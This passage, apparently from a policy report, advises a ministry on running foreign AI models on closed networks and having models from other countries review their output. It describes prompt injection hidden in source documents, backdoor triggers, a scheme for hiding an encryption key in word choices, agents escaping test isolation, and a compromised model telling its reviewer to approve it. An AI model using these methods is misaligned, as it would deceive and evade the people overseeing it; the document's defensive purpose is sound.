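Accounts differ slightly on which models the draft covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) treats important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control and adds a training-compute threshold. On this reading, the draft would cover more models.

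The draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence, but it would count deploying a covered model on servers abroad as an export. This is nearly the opposite of the American order, which stopped people from using a hosted model. The closed network that would have protected the ministry in June depends on a kind of transfer that China now proposes to license.

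The exceptions are generous, however. The controls would exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Chinese open-weight releases could therefore continue under the draft, but Beijing could use the licence requirement to hold one back if it stopped granting licences automatically.

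The ministry can prepare by downloading any model it might want, along with its licence and the software needed to run it, before deciding whether to use it.

### The closed-network procedure

Suppose the ministry chooses a Chinese open-weight model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The files come to about a terabyte, and copying them to a drive at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly an hour and a half.

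The ministry should download the model from the account linked on the developer's own website, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. It then computes a checksum, or hash, of each file with a standard method such as SHA-256. A match with the checksum on the download page shows that the file arrived intact, but an intruder who controlled the page could have replaced both the file and the checksum. The ministry should therefore also get the checksum from a second source, such as a university that downloaded the model on its release date. Downloading through a connection that does not identify the ministry also makes it harder for anyone to send the ministry a different version from the one other users get.

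The malicious code that Microsoft warns of can hide in older file formats such as Python's "pickle", in which many developers once distributed weights. The newer safetensors format holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. A model's folder may contain other files that still need checking. Some models come with their own Python code, and most have a template that wraps each user's request in standard text before it reaches the model. Someone who altered the template could add a hidden instruction to every request without changing the weights.

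The weights need serving software, the program that loads them and passes requests to them. This software usually comes from different people than the model does, and it has its own faults. In 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, fixed a flaw that in one configuration let anyone who could reach a certain network port run code on the machine. The ministry should first install the software on a test machine with an internet connection, record every file it fetches and every address it contacts, and then repeat the installation offline using only the recorded files. This trial will also show whether the software sends usage statistics to its makers by default, as some programs do.

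On the closed network, staff should remove wireless cards and check the separate management port that most servers have for remote maintenance. They should also block the model server from reaching other machines on the network that it doesn't need to use. In 2026 AI agents got out of test environments that their developers believed were isolated, so the ministry has to test its isolation. A tester inside the network should try to reach a machine outside it, and repeat the test after every maintenance visit.

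For each request, the ministry should log the user, the documents the model read, its answer, and the checksum of the model in use. If researchers later discover a backdoor in one version of the model, the ministry will need this log to find the affected summaries. The log will also be one of the ministry's most sensitive collections, since anyone reading it could see what the analysts were worried about and when.

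Updates are the riskiest routine operation because they require someone to bring files in from outside. In 2008 malicious code from a flash drive infected a US military laptop in the Middle East and spread to classified and unclassified networks, as deputy defence secretary William Lynn disclosed in 2010. The usual precaution is a separate scanning station, where staff examine the files and copy them to a fresh drive or a write-once disc. Some organisations instead use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The ministry should also keep the old version of the model in case the new one fails its acceptance tests.

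| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | The files are an altered copy | The checksum differs from the one obtained through a second channel |
| Copy them across | A file arrives damaged or incomplete | Checksums inside and outside differ; the model fails to load or writes nonsense |
| Load the files | One of them contains a program | The loader asks permission to run code, or starts another process |
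| Serve the model | Staff install the wrong template or settings | Scores fall on a fixed set of test reports |
| Cut connections | Someone forgets a cable, port or radio link | A test message gets out, or sensors record an attempt to connect |
| Log use | Some requests bypass the log | The server's count of requests is higher than the log's |
| Bring in updates | Malware comes in, or security fixes do not | The scanning station raises an alarm; installed versions appear on lists of known flaws |

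A closed network makes some of these signs easier to spot. No program on it should be trying to contact an outside address, so the ministry can investigate every attempt. On an office network, programs make such connections all day, and one more attracts no attention.

Even a model that passes every check may carry a backdoor from its training, and scanning the weights for one is a separate task.

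### Closed models on military networks

A closed model can also run without an internet connection if its developer or a partner cloud company installs it on the customer's network. Suppliers may call this "air-gapped" or "sovereign" AI, but it gives the customer fewer rights than an open-weight model does.

NATO has bought a platform of this kind. In November 2025, Google Cloud and the NATO Communications and Information Agency announced a contract to provide the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud to the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland. The platform is designed to run without any connection to Google, and Google offers its Gemini models on it. The announcement was mainly about control over data and did not include terms for who may hold, update or withdraw a model, which a buyer in the ministry's position would most need to see.

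More is known about Claude on the US military's classified networks, because the arrangement ended in a lawsuit. From late 2024, Anthropic supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir, with the model running on Amazon's classified cloud. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

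During the litigation, the government's side said Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off or alter the model on those systems, and that any update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider. This is one party's account, but it is what one would expect of a properly closed network. Anthropic's influence came from the contract, which limited how the military could use Claude, and from its control over future versions.

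A foreign ministry would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon was. The June order covered access by foreign nationals wherever they were, with no obvious exception for a copy of the model in a foreign government's building. If the ministry had a closed copy of Fable 5, Anthropic might have had to tell it to stop using the model, even if the company couldn't enforce that.

| | Open-weight model run by the ministry | Closed model installed by its developer |
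|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The ministry, which can make further copies | The machine in the ministry or its cloud provider, under the developer's licence |
| Who decides on updates | The ministry, choosing from what developers publish | The developer offers them; the ministry can usually refuse |
| Who can withdraw the model | Nobody can take back the copy | The developer, under the contract; its government, by an order to the developer |
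| Can the ministry examine the weights? | Yes | Only if the contract allows it |

Before signing, the ministry should find out whether the software needs a licence key that expires. If it does, the developer can stop the model, even across an air gap, by not renewing the key. The contract should also state what happens to the installed copy if the developer's government forbids further supply, and whether the ministry may keep running it without support. The developer may be unable to promise much, since a contract does not override an export-control order, but its answer will show the ministry how long it must be able to manage without the developer.

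In return, the ministry may get a stronger model and a supplier responsible for fixing it. Some states will reasonably prefer that, particularly if they already depend on the same country for aircraft and intelligence. An ally that trusts the United States with its fighter jets' software may not lose much by trusting it with a model too, though one order from Washington could then interrupt more of what the ally relies on.

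### What an air gap does not stop

A model's dispositions are in its weights, so a closed network does not remove them, including any tendency to refuse requests or write flawed code of the kind CrowdStrike found. A backdoor can also work without an outside connection. Its trigger can be a name in a report or the date at the top of a page, which the ministry's own staff will enter during their work.

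Isolation can even make a fault last longer. The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for all customers at once, and users who notice something odd can discuss it publicly. On a closed network, the fault remains until someone outside reads about it and arranges to bring in the fix.

Anything useful that the model produces will eventually leave the closed network. Code is the clearest danger, because an attacker can exploit its flaws once it runs on a machine with an internet connection. The ministry can limit this risk by letting only readable source code out, having someone review it as they would a contractor's work, and building the program outside the network.

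Advice is harder to control than files. An officer who believes a slanted assessment of a neighbour's navy can repeat its errors when briefing the minister. Searching staff for USB drives would not prevent this, because no file has to leave the network.

A compromised model could also hide data in ordinary text. If a summary has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of words can encode 20 bits, and 13 such summaries could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Someone outside would need to obtain the summaries and know the code. There is no known case of this, and it should worry the ministry much less than flawed programs do. But a careful human reader could clear a document for release without being able to detect the data hidden in it.

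The ministry's staff also bring source documents for its reports into the network, and foreign governments, companies or members of the public wrote many of them. Any of these documents can contain hidden instructions like those in CAISI's hijacking tests. An adversary who expects the ministry to collect a certain document could add a line to it, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to leave out the paragraph on ship movements. The adversary does not need access to the network or any link to the model's developer.

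How much harm a hidden instruction does depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model reads one report at a time and can only return a summary, the instruction can spoil only that summary. If it can search the whole archive, write files and act on what it finds, one poisoned document can affect work on many others, and may do so again each time a search retrieves it. The ministry can contain most of the damage by giving the model few permissions and treating every incoming document as untrusted. This includes documents that have passed the malware scan, which looks for harmful programs and not for instructions to a language model written in ordinary sentences.

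## Having a model from another country review the work

To find out that a summary leaves out a ship movement, someone has to compare the summary with the report. A closed network or a malware scan won't reveal the omission, and the ministry's staff cannot make that comparison 100,000 times a month. A second model can, and if its developer answers to a different government, one government is unlikely to have tampered with both models.

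### Comparing two answers or reviewing one draft

Both models can do the task separately so that someone can compare their answers, or one can review the other's draft. Microsoft offers both designs in Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced a "Critique" mode, in which one model writes a report and another evaluates it, and a "Council" mode, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report. Microsoft says a summary then shows where the reports agree and diverge and what each one adds. The user picks one report or combines them. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reports that Critique costs about 20 per cent more than a single model and Council about 2.5 times as much as a single model.

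When the models work separately, the first one's wording cannot influence the second. If the American model leaves out the paragraph on ship movements, the French model's summary may still include it. But two good summaries of the same report rarely match word for word, so the ministry has to decide which differences count as disagreement. It could have each model fill in a form for every report (which ships, where, when, who did what) and compare the entries. If the models write code, it could run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

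A third model can compare two free-form answers, but its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in reverse order. The ministry should therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the verdict changes.

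If the ministry has the second model's weights, it can also measure disagreement without a written review, by recording how uncertain the second model is as it reads the first one's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested this with small models from several countries, with mixed results. On one set of questions, the uncertainty of Alibaba's Qwen predicted errors by the American model OLMo better than OLMo's own uncertainty did. When Mistral's French model read Qwen's answers, Qwen's own uncertainty was the better predictor.

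For summaries, reviewing a draft is usually the better design. It costs less, and the reviewer can check the draft against the source report and list specific faults. The ministry should define a fault narrowly, for example as an omitted or changed fact that could alter an officer's decision, because a reviewer asked to look for "any problems" will nearly always find some. Separate answers are more useful for judgements with no source text to check, such as whether a neighbour's naval exercise is cover for something else.

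### Song's experiment

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model from another developer finds errors that the drafting model misses in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song's records indicate that Claude also planted the 150 errors, five in each item, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

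Song then ran 900 review sessions, 90 for each of ten arrangements. In four arrangements, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new session. In the other six, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, each either with or without the request that had produced the item. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. The table shows the main comparison, which uses one review of each item per reviewer.

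| Reviews of each item | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude in a new session | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude in separate new sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| One each by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

Replacing Claude's second review with one by GPT-5.4 raised the number of errors found by 21, or 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as Claude's two reviews combined, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song checked this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items for which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

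The two models also missed many of the same errors, probably because some errors are hard for any model to spot. GPT-5.4 found only 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, GPT-5.4 would have found about 43 per cent of the 94, its rate on the whole set. That is about 40 errors, which would have brought the pair's total to about 96.

Weak reviewers did not help. Averaged over all sessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20 per cent of the planted errors with the original request and 24 per cent without it, while Claude found 27 per cent in a new session. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was the only arrangement that scored significantly worse than Claude in a new session. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model outscored all four with Claude, but on code Claude in a new session scored highest. Song did not test these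 differences by type of work for significance.

The experiment has serious limits. It has a single author, Song, and has not been formally peer reviewed. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best run. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pair found between 67 and 85 errors and the Claude pair between 45 and 64. The matching program searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings and exaggerated the benefit of the outside model. Song also repeated the comparison on a public set of model errors, where the mixed pair was ahead by only half a percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

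For the ministry, the largest gap is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. Song tested different developers and not different countries.

### Studies that pair American, Chinese and European models

In several other studies, a model from one country checks a model from another. None compares a foreign reviewer with an equally strong reviewer from the drafting model's own country, which is the comparison the ministry needs.

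In the most recent of these studies, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), seven American and three Chinese models reviewed one another's code, and their own, without being told who wrote it. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta paired each of 109 programs that the model had wrongly submitted as finished with a correct program by the same model for the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 programs and could write and run its own tests. The table shows four of the reviewers.

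| Reviewer | Developer's country | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 40.4% | 58.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 92.4% | 3.5% |

These are poor results. GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong programs barely more often than correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected the wrong program and accepted the correct one in only 19 per cent of pairs. The programs were hard cases, since the drafting model had already missed their errors, but those are the cases the ministry wants a reviewer for.

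*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence for using a different model. The study tested 37 models, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek families, on tasks from logic puzzles to general knowledge. Checking by a model from another family improved results more than checking by the same model or another in its family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes. However, the study grouped models by family rather than country, so DeepSeek checking Qwen counts as checking by another family even though both developers are Chinese.

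*PROVE* (2026) suggests that a reviewer's strength may matter more than its nationality. It measured how well models detect wrong answers about medical images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5.4, an American model, checked the answers instead of the model that wrote them, the score rose by 0.196 for answers from Claude, which is also American, and by 0.194 for answers from Qwen, which is Chinese. If using a reviewer from another country helped much, Qwen should have gained more. However, this compares only one pair of models, and GPT-5.4 was the best checker in the study.

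There is less evidence on political subjects. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score other models' answers about international conflicts for bias, then had the Chinese model GLM-4.7 rescore every answer. The two judges' rankings of the models were consistent with each other and supported the same main conclusions.

The errors in these experiments were ordinary mistakes or faults that a researcher had planted openly. For ordinary mistakes, the ministry can reasonably choose the strongest reviewer that differs from its drafting model, wherever it comes from. The main reason to use a foreign reviewer is to catch deliberate faults and state-imposed censorship, and these studies do not test whether it does.

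### What the reviewer sees and whether it knows the author

The reviewing model must see the source report. Without it, the model can detect that a summary contradicts itself but not that a paragraph is missing. The reviewer does not need the drafting model's reasoning or the conversation that produced the draft, and seeing them could lead it to make the same mistake as the drafting model.

It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the drafting model's instructions. When Song withheld the original request, the two Gemini models scored slightly better and GPT-5.4 about the same, but Song did not test whether the changes were statistically significant. A code reviewer usually needs the request, because without it the reviewer cannot tell that a requested function is missing.

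Hidden instructions in a source document reach both the drafting model and the reviewing model. A compromised drafting model could also use its summary to instruct the reviewing model to approve it. The reviewing model should therefore only be able to return its findings.

The ministry should hide the drafting model's name from the reviewer, but this will not remove all favouritism. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the author labels on security plans and had four American models score them. On average, a model gave a plan the same score whether or not the plan carried that model's name. But in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where no names appeared, the three GPT models each accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong programs and only 37 to 52 per cent of other models' wrong programs. The favouritism must come from something in the code itself. It can also extend to a developer's other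 models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. If the ministry drafts with one GPT model, it should not use another to review the work.

Country names in a report could also affect the reviewer. The ministry can test for this by having the reviewer check the same summaries twice, once with the real names and once with neutral labels in both the report and the summary. *Poli-Bias* found that hiding country names changed its judge's scores only slightly, but the ministry's reviewing model may behave differently.

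### Why most flags will be false

Suppose 500 of the ministry's 100,000 monthly summaries are seriously distorted, and the reviewing model has a recall of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It would flag 200 of the distorted summaries and 4,975 of the 99,500 sound ones. Only about 4 per cent of its 5,175 flags would be correct.

The other 300 distorted summaries pass and are among the 94,825 that were not flagged. A summary that has passed review therefore has about a 0.32 per cent chance of being distorted, compared with 0.5 per cent before. An analyst who assumes a summary is correct because it passed review will overestimate how much the review reduced the risk of distortion.

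Catching more of the distorted summaries would not raise the share of correct flags much. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of them instead of 40, about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters far more because sound summaries are so much more common than distorted ones. For half the flags to be correct while the reviewer still caught 40 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about one sound summary in 500. A reviewer that performed on summaries as GPT-6 Astra did on code would flag about 58,000 sound ones a month, and its flags would be hardly more accurate than picking summaries at random.

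The ministry could review only high-stakes outputs, such as the 2,000 summaries a month that go to the minister or to operational commanders. If distortion is as common among these as elsewhere, ten are distorted. The reviewer catches four and raises about 100 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is still about 4 per cent, but a small team can check every flag against the source.

The share of flags that are real rises only if high-stakes summaries are more likely to be distorted, which could happen if an adversary targeted them or if the model handles sensitive subjects badly. If 5 per cent were distorted, the reviewer would catch 40 of the 100 distorted summaries and raise 95 false alarms, so about 30 per cent of flags would be real. The ministry should therefore select reports by their risk of distortion as well as their importance. Reports about a dispute involving the drafting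 model's home government are an obvious choice.

Even then, 60 of the 100 distorted summaries would pass. For the few dozen summaries that matter most, having a person read the full report is safer.

### Who can stop an output

The ministry also has to decide what happens when a reviewer flags an output. A single reviewer can report its findings without blocking the output. With several reviewers, the ministry can let any one of them block an output or require two out of three to agree before blocking it. The table applies these rules to the 100,000 summaries, assuming that each reviewer has the same recall and false-alarm rate as before and that the reviewers' errors are independent.

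| Rule | Distorted summaries caught, out of 500 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reports | 200 | 4,975 | 4% |
| Any of three can block | 392 | 14,191 | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 176 | 721 | 20% |

Under these assumptions, the majority rule looks best for bulk work. It catches almost as many distorted summaries as a single reviewer does, with about a seventh of the false alarms. But real reviewers make some of the same errors, and if they made all the same errors, every row would match the first.

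*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that a panel of models can miss most errors. Fourteen models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, judged advice that other models had written for students about errors in their programs. Most caught less than a quarter of the invalid advice, and a majority vote caught only 19 per cent. Rejecting advice whenever at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 31 per cent, and the panel still accepted over 95 per cent of the valid advice. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using advice that people had already marked, and the ministry would have to set its own threshold in the same way.

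Nearly 10 per cent of the verdicts in that study were missing or unusable, often because a model had not followed the required format. The ministry should decide in advance how to treat a missing verdict. If it counts as approval, a reviewer can let a fault through by failing to answer.

A compromised reviewer has a different effect under each rule. If the only reviewer never flags faults on a subject, the review gives no protection on that subject. Under a veto rule, one reviewer's failure to flag a fault cannot hide it if another reports it, but a hostile reviewer can block any output. Under a majority rule, no model can approve or block an output alone, which is the rule's main attraction for a state that does not fully trust any of its suppliers. The rule still protects less when one of the three reviewers is compromised. If that reviewer never flags reports about a certain strait, both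 of the others must flag a distortion for it to be caught, and recall on those reports falls from 35 to 16 per cent.

The majority rule also fails if two of the three models come from developers under the same government, and that government compels both. The ministry could use an American, a Chinese and a French reviewer, but one of them would then come from the same country as the drafting model, unless the drafting model came from a fourth country. On subjects that concern that reviewer's home country, it may be wiser to let either of the other two reviewers alone send a summary to a person.

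A third reviewer adds little beyond this protection. In Song's experiment, the third reviewer found only two more errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that going from one judge to two reduced bias the most, and that adding more than three helped only slightly.

#### Summaries

For ordinary summaries, one reviewer that only reports is usually enough. The ministry can attach each finding to the summary, next to the passage it concerns, where an analyst will see it on opening the summary. Nobody then has to resolve all 5,175 flags a month, because many of the summaries will never influence a decision. If the ministry can run three reviewers, a two-of-three rule produces about 900 flags, few enough for a team to examine.

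If any reviewer flags one of the 2,000 high-stakes summaries, a person should check the flag before the summary is delivered. Under this rule, three independent reviewers would catch about eight of the ten distorted summaries and raise about 284 false alarms a month. Requiring a majority to flag a summary would cut the false alarms to about 14 but catch only three or four distorted summaries, which makes it the worse choice at this volume.

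#### Code

A veto suits code because a program can usually wait a day, while code with a security flaw may stay in use for years. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that a needless rejection does little damage if a model makes the repair. They rejected correct programs at random, and about 98 per cent of the resulting repairs left the program working. When they rejected 10 per cent of correct programs, the share of long projects that the models completed fell by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the check.

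Claude Opus 5.5's false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would therefore be tolerable for a reviewer with a veto, but GPT-6 Astra's 58 per cent would not. The ministry should also require the reviewer to support each veto with a failing test or the exact line at fault. Cuadron and Gupta found that naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of unexplained rejection. Since most wrong programs in their study passed review, the ministry still needs its ordinary tests and security scans.

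#### Targeting advice

If a model recommends a target, any reviewing model should be able to stop the recommendation, because nobody can undo a strike. An officer should then examine the original evidence, even when all the models agree, since they may share an error. The commander also needs the power to overrule a veto, because a compromised reviewer could otherwise hold up every strike during a war. The commander should record the reason for overruling it.

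No model should have a veto over warnings of an incoming attack, because one compromised model could then suppress a true warning. Any model should be able to raise a warning and none should be able to cancel it. The officer on duty then decides whether it is real. The ministry is guarding against the worse error in each case, which is a wrongful strike when models review a strike and a missed attack when they review a warning.

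### How people should settle disagreements

The adjudicator, the person who decides whether a flag is right, should know the subject and be able to read the source report in its original language. A software engineer without that background cannot tell whether a summary has softened a threat in a diplomatic note. The screen should show the flagged sentence next to the matching passage in the report, without naming either model, so that the adjudicator does not side with the supplier they trust more.

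The reviewer's severity ratings are an unreliable guide to which flags to read first. In Song's experiment, outside models labelled 70 per cent of their correct findings major or critical, but gave the same labels to 55 per cent of their false alarms. About 9 per cent of the false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and these were often claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. A foreign model may similarly flag a small naval base because it has never encountered the name. The ministry can reduce such errors by giving the reviewer a list of local names.

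When a panel splits two to one, a person should decide rather than accept the majority vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of models that judged code. The panels wrongly rejected 34 per cent of correct programs when a single vote could have changed the result, and 7.5 per cent when it could not.

Reviewers may also disagree only because one model is stricter than the others. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three American models judged the same answers. Claude passed 64 per cent of them, GPT-5.4 54 per cent and Gemini 42 per cent. Even the two models that agreed most often disagreed on 11 per cent of the answers. The ministry should test all its reviewers on the same marked summaries before counting their votes.

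When 96 per cent of flags are false, adjudicators will learn to dismiss them quickly. Staff can counter this by adding summaries they have deliberately distorted and checking whether the adjudicators still confirm the flags on them. They can also use these summaries to measure the reviewing model's recall. If staff distort 200 summaries and the reviewer flags 80, its recall is about 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Finding natural examples would take much longer, since a person would have to read more than 300 unflagged summaries to find one that is distorted. The planted distortions should resemble the faults the ministry fears, because a reviewer that catches wrong dates may still overlook a missing paragraph.

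The ministry should record every decision, including adjudicators' decisions to dismiss flags. One confirmed omission is probably an ordinary mistake. If several confirmed omissions concern the same strait, staff should search the log for every report that mentions it and run paired prompts that differ only in the strait's name.

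## How far models from different countries fail independently

A reviewing model can catch another model's fault only if it does not have the same fault. When the ministry has a French model review an American model's summaries, it assumes that the two models usually fail on different reports. If each got 10 per cent of reports wrong and their errors were independent, both would fail on 1 per cent of reports. If half of the French model's errors fell on reports that the American model also got wrong, that figure would be 5 per cent.

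How independently models from different countries fail depends on the cause of the fault. Ordinary errors often overlap, because developers everywhere train their models on much of the same material. A secret loyalty exists only if somebody planted it, so there is no obvious reason for a rival developer's model to share it. Misalignment, in which training gives a model aims that nobody intended, could affect several developers' models at once because the developers use similar methods.

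### Honest errors

Multiple-choice questions allow the clearest measurements, because there are only a few ways to be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time. The actual models' wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

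When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than an average pair. The strong models the ministry would most like to combine are therefore the ones whose errors overlap most. Kim and colleagues compared models by developer but not by the developer's country.

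Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. A Google model and one from Writer, another American company, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The ministry may also want forecasts, such as the chance that a neighbour will close a strait. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and compared the models' errors. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Some of the outcomes may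 have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the questions where this was most likely barely changed the result.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that surprises don't explain all of it, though those figures come from different questions. All three models were American and are now old, so the study is weak evidence about pairing an American model with a French or Chinese one.

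States outside the United States and China have another reason to expect models to make the same errors, because most models probably saw little about these states in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. On an important question of national law, the ministry should have a lawyer read the dissenting answers before it accepts the majority's.

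### How many independent models a panel is worth

A standard formula converts a group of models with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose N models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ. The average of their errors then has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average for M independent models would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives:

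M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0, the N models count as N independent models, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. Adding models soon stops helping, because M, the effective number of independent models, can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.4, even a thousand models count as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to small models from the United States (Llama), France (Mistral) and China (Qwen and GLM). Each model had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions that people often get wrong. Errors by different models had an average correlation of 0.396, so ten such models would be equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.396), or about 2.2, independent ones. Ten copies of the same model, with a correlation of 0.679, would be equivalent to 1.4. The choice of questions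 may have raised these correlations, since a popular misconception is likely to appear in every developer's training data.

Begin and colleagues also traced part of the problem to a common stage of post-training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. They compared versions of an American open model, Tulu 3, before and after this stage. The error correlation between copies of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and the rise was similar for the 70-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the training makes one model's answers more uniform. It could plausibly also make American and Chinese models err more alike if their developers train for similar preferences, but the comparison did not test this.

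The correlation between models' errors varies widely by task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judged which of two responses was better, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The table applies the formula to a panel of three models.

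| Models and task | Error correlation | Three models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Three American models making forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Image models from different families (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Small models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Open-weight judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 2.1 |

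The formula describes averages, but in a review one flag can be enough. Suppose two reviewing models each catch 200 of the ministry's 500 distorted summaries, or 40 per cent. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 320. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses they would catch about 272, and with 0.77 about 227. The second reviewer would therefore add 120 summaries if the misses were independent, but only about 27 at the higher correlation. These correlations come from other tasks, so the ministry would have to measure its own by giving both reviewers the same planted distortions.

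Correlation also affects which reviewer to choose. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions can be a better choice. The reviewer must still be competent, since the weakest one in Song's experiment found fewer errors than the drafting model found in its own work.

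### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers tested the same assumption on human programmers forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, admitted only programs that passed 200 tests, and then ran every program on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the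 programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or textbook is an unlikely cause. Students could make the same mistake without copying each other. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

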